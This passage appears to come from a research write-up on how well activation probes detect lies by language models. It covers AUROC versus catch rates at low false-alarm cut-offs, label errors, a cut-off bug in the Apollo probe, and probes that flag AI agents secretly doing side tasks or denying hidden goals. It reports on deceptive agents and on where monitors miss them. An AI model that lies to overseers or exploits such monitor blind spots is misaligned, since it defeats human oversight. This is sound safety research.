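| Llama 70B | The model's own replies | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | An existing dataset | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, all four values were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the working cut-off, the probe flagged 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one.

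Some of these labels are doubtful. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe. The reply labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive both admit that explosives disguised as religious artefacts passed through undetected, and the probe gives them almost the same score. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat the low scores as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because many of the missed lies are subtle. The judge that classified the replies agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

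Label errors can also be much more common among replies labelled as spontaneous lies than that agreement rate suggests. Suppose 5% of uninstructed replies are lies, and a judge correctly labels 90% of them but wrongly labels 5% of honest replies as lies. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge labels 45 real lies and about 48 honest replies as lies. More than half of the labelled lies are honest, so a perfect detector scores about 0.74 against the judge's labels.

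With that much error, the correction would raise the best spontaneous result from 0.72 to 0.96, but the other probe's 0.53 on the same model only to 0.56. Wrong labels therefore don't explain why the two probes differ. The samples are small enough for chance to matter, but the probe trained on an existing dataset appears to miss spontaneous lies for reasons other than wrong labels.

### Corrected scores and deployed detectors

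A valid correction for label error gives a better estimate of how well a detector will find real lies, because mislabelled test answers distort the evaluation without making the detector worse. Correcting for noise is different because noise is part of the detector. A monitor that takes one reading performs at the observed level, not the noise-corrected one.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 from a single reading, and its scores have a reliability of 0.5 within each class and are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes.

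| Readings averaged | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0.93 | 40% |

The 0.93 is reasonable evidence that the model's activations carry a strong signal, but a company that runs the probe once per answer would still catch only 19% of lies. The company could get part of the benefit by asking a follow-up question in four wordings, but this would take more computation, and the monitor would still have to classify the one answer that the user received.

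A strong signal also does not show that the model uses it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on both spontaneous and instructed lies, and also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activations. It found that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

#### A high AUROC with few lies caught

A probe can miss most lies at a strict cut-off even when its observed AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and labelled a report as deceptive when it misled the user about what the agent had observed or done. One probe detected explicit false claims with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 56.8% when the false-alarm rate was 2%, and all of them when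 it was 5%.

If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would have implied a detection rate of about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The formula is unreliable here because the result depends on a few of the highest-scoring honest reports. The sample was also small, as the 18.9% is 7 of 37 cases, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%.

The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread, because Zhang and colleagues set the 1% limit for each neutral turn of a conversation but counted detections over whole tasks, which averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, 1% per turn would become 15% per task. If the AUROC uses the same task scores, the actual rate can be at most about 2.6% of honest tasks, because a cut-off that catches 18.9% of cases with a higher false-alarm rate is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.979. Other detectors may have a higher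 rate per task.

This probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed conversations by Gemini agents. The probe may help find misleading reports, but even a perfect correction for measurement error wouldn't make its score evidence of what Gemini believed.

#### How a cut-off changed a headline result

The developers of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method was supposed to average the score over each reply and then find the cut-off that flagged 1% of replies. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and took the cut-off from those.

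With the intended method, the share of lies caught on a role-play test fell to 73.2%. The original cut-off must have been too low, so it would also have flagged too many honest replies. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would have flagged about 12% of honest replies instead of the intended 1%. Such a mistake doesn't affect AUROC because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Wrong labels also matter more at strict cut-offs. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their *Telling FIBS* training data are wrong. If 0.74% of the answers labelled honest in a test set were actually lies, a perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a 0.74% false-alarm rate. That is most of a 1% limit, although the same errors would lower AUROC by less than 0.01.

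### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help find bad behaviour alongside other tools, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that it can justify a confident claim about belief, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

The weak hope has good support. *Telling FIBS* tested probes for detecting hidden side tasks that AI agents carried out in simulated work environments. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that used only the agents' actions, and the probes took much less compute to run. The labels recorded what the agents did, so doubts about what the agents believed matter less here. Measured performance is the relevant figure because an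 operator wants to know how many harmful actions the monitor will catch.

The strong hope needs a very high detection rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. The strongest probe in *Telling FIBS* caught a median of 40% of lies when it flagged 2% of honest denials. At those rates, the chance of a hidden goal would fall only from 50% to 38%. To lower the chance to 5%, the probe would have to catch about 95% of such lies. The probe came close to that for only one of the eight organisms, the one that promoted Bird Labs.

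An auditor has more time than a live monitor and can ask many questions. If the probe missed lies independently, about six unflagged denials would reduce the chance of a hidden goal to 5%. A noise-corrected score could be relevant here because it estimates what such an auditor might achieve. But errors that repeat for a particular secret don't average out. The same probe caught only 17% of lies by the organism that promotes itself and 5% of those by the one that fails maths questions, so six unflagged denials could be poor evidence of honesty.

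### What to report with a corrected score

A corrected AUROC is easy to misread without the measurements behind it. A paper that gives one should also report:

- The observed AUROC, and which correction changed it. A label correction and a noise correction should appear as separate steps.
- The share of lies caught at a stated false-alarm rate, with the number of lies tested. The paper should say whether the rate applies to a token, a turn or a whole conversation, and which data set the cut-off.
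- The evidence for p − q, with a range of plausible values. It should come from a source other than the detector or the text that the detector reads.
- Reliability within lies and within honest answers, the number of readings, and what varied between them.
- Results for each kind of lie. In particular, spontaneous lies shouldn't disappear into an average dominated by instructed ones.
- The target of the detector. von Klinski and colleagues note that some detectors presented as deception probes effectively learn from examples of lying, which is a narrower target.
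- Results for simple alternatives, such as asking the model whether it lied or asking another model whether it knows the fact.

For the Apollo probe on trained models, such a report would give an observed AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The label-corrected AUROC could be between 0.75 and 0.89 if the chain-of-thought judge's limit holds, and higher if it doesn't. The report would give no noise-corrected figure until someone scored the same answers more than once.
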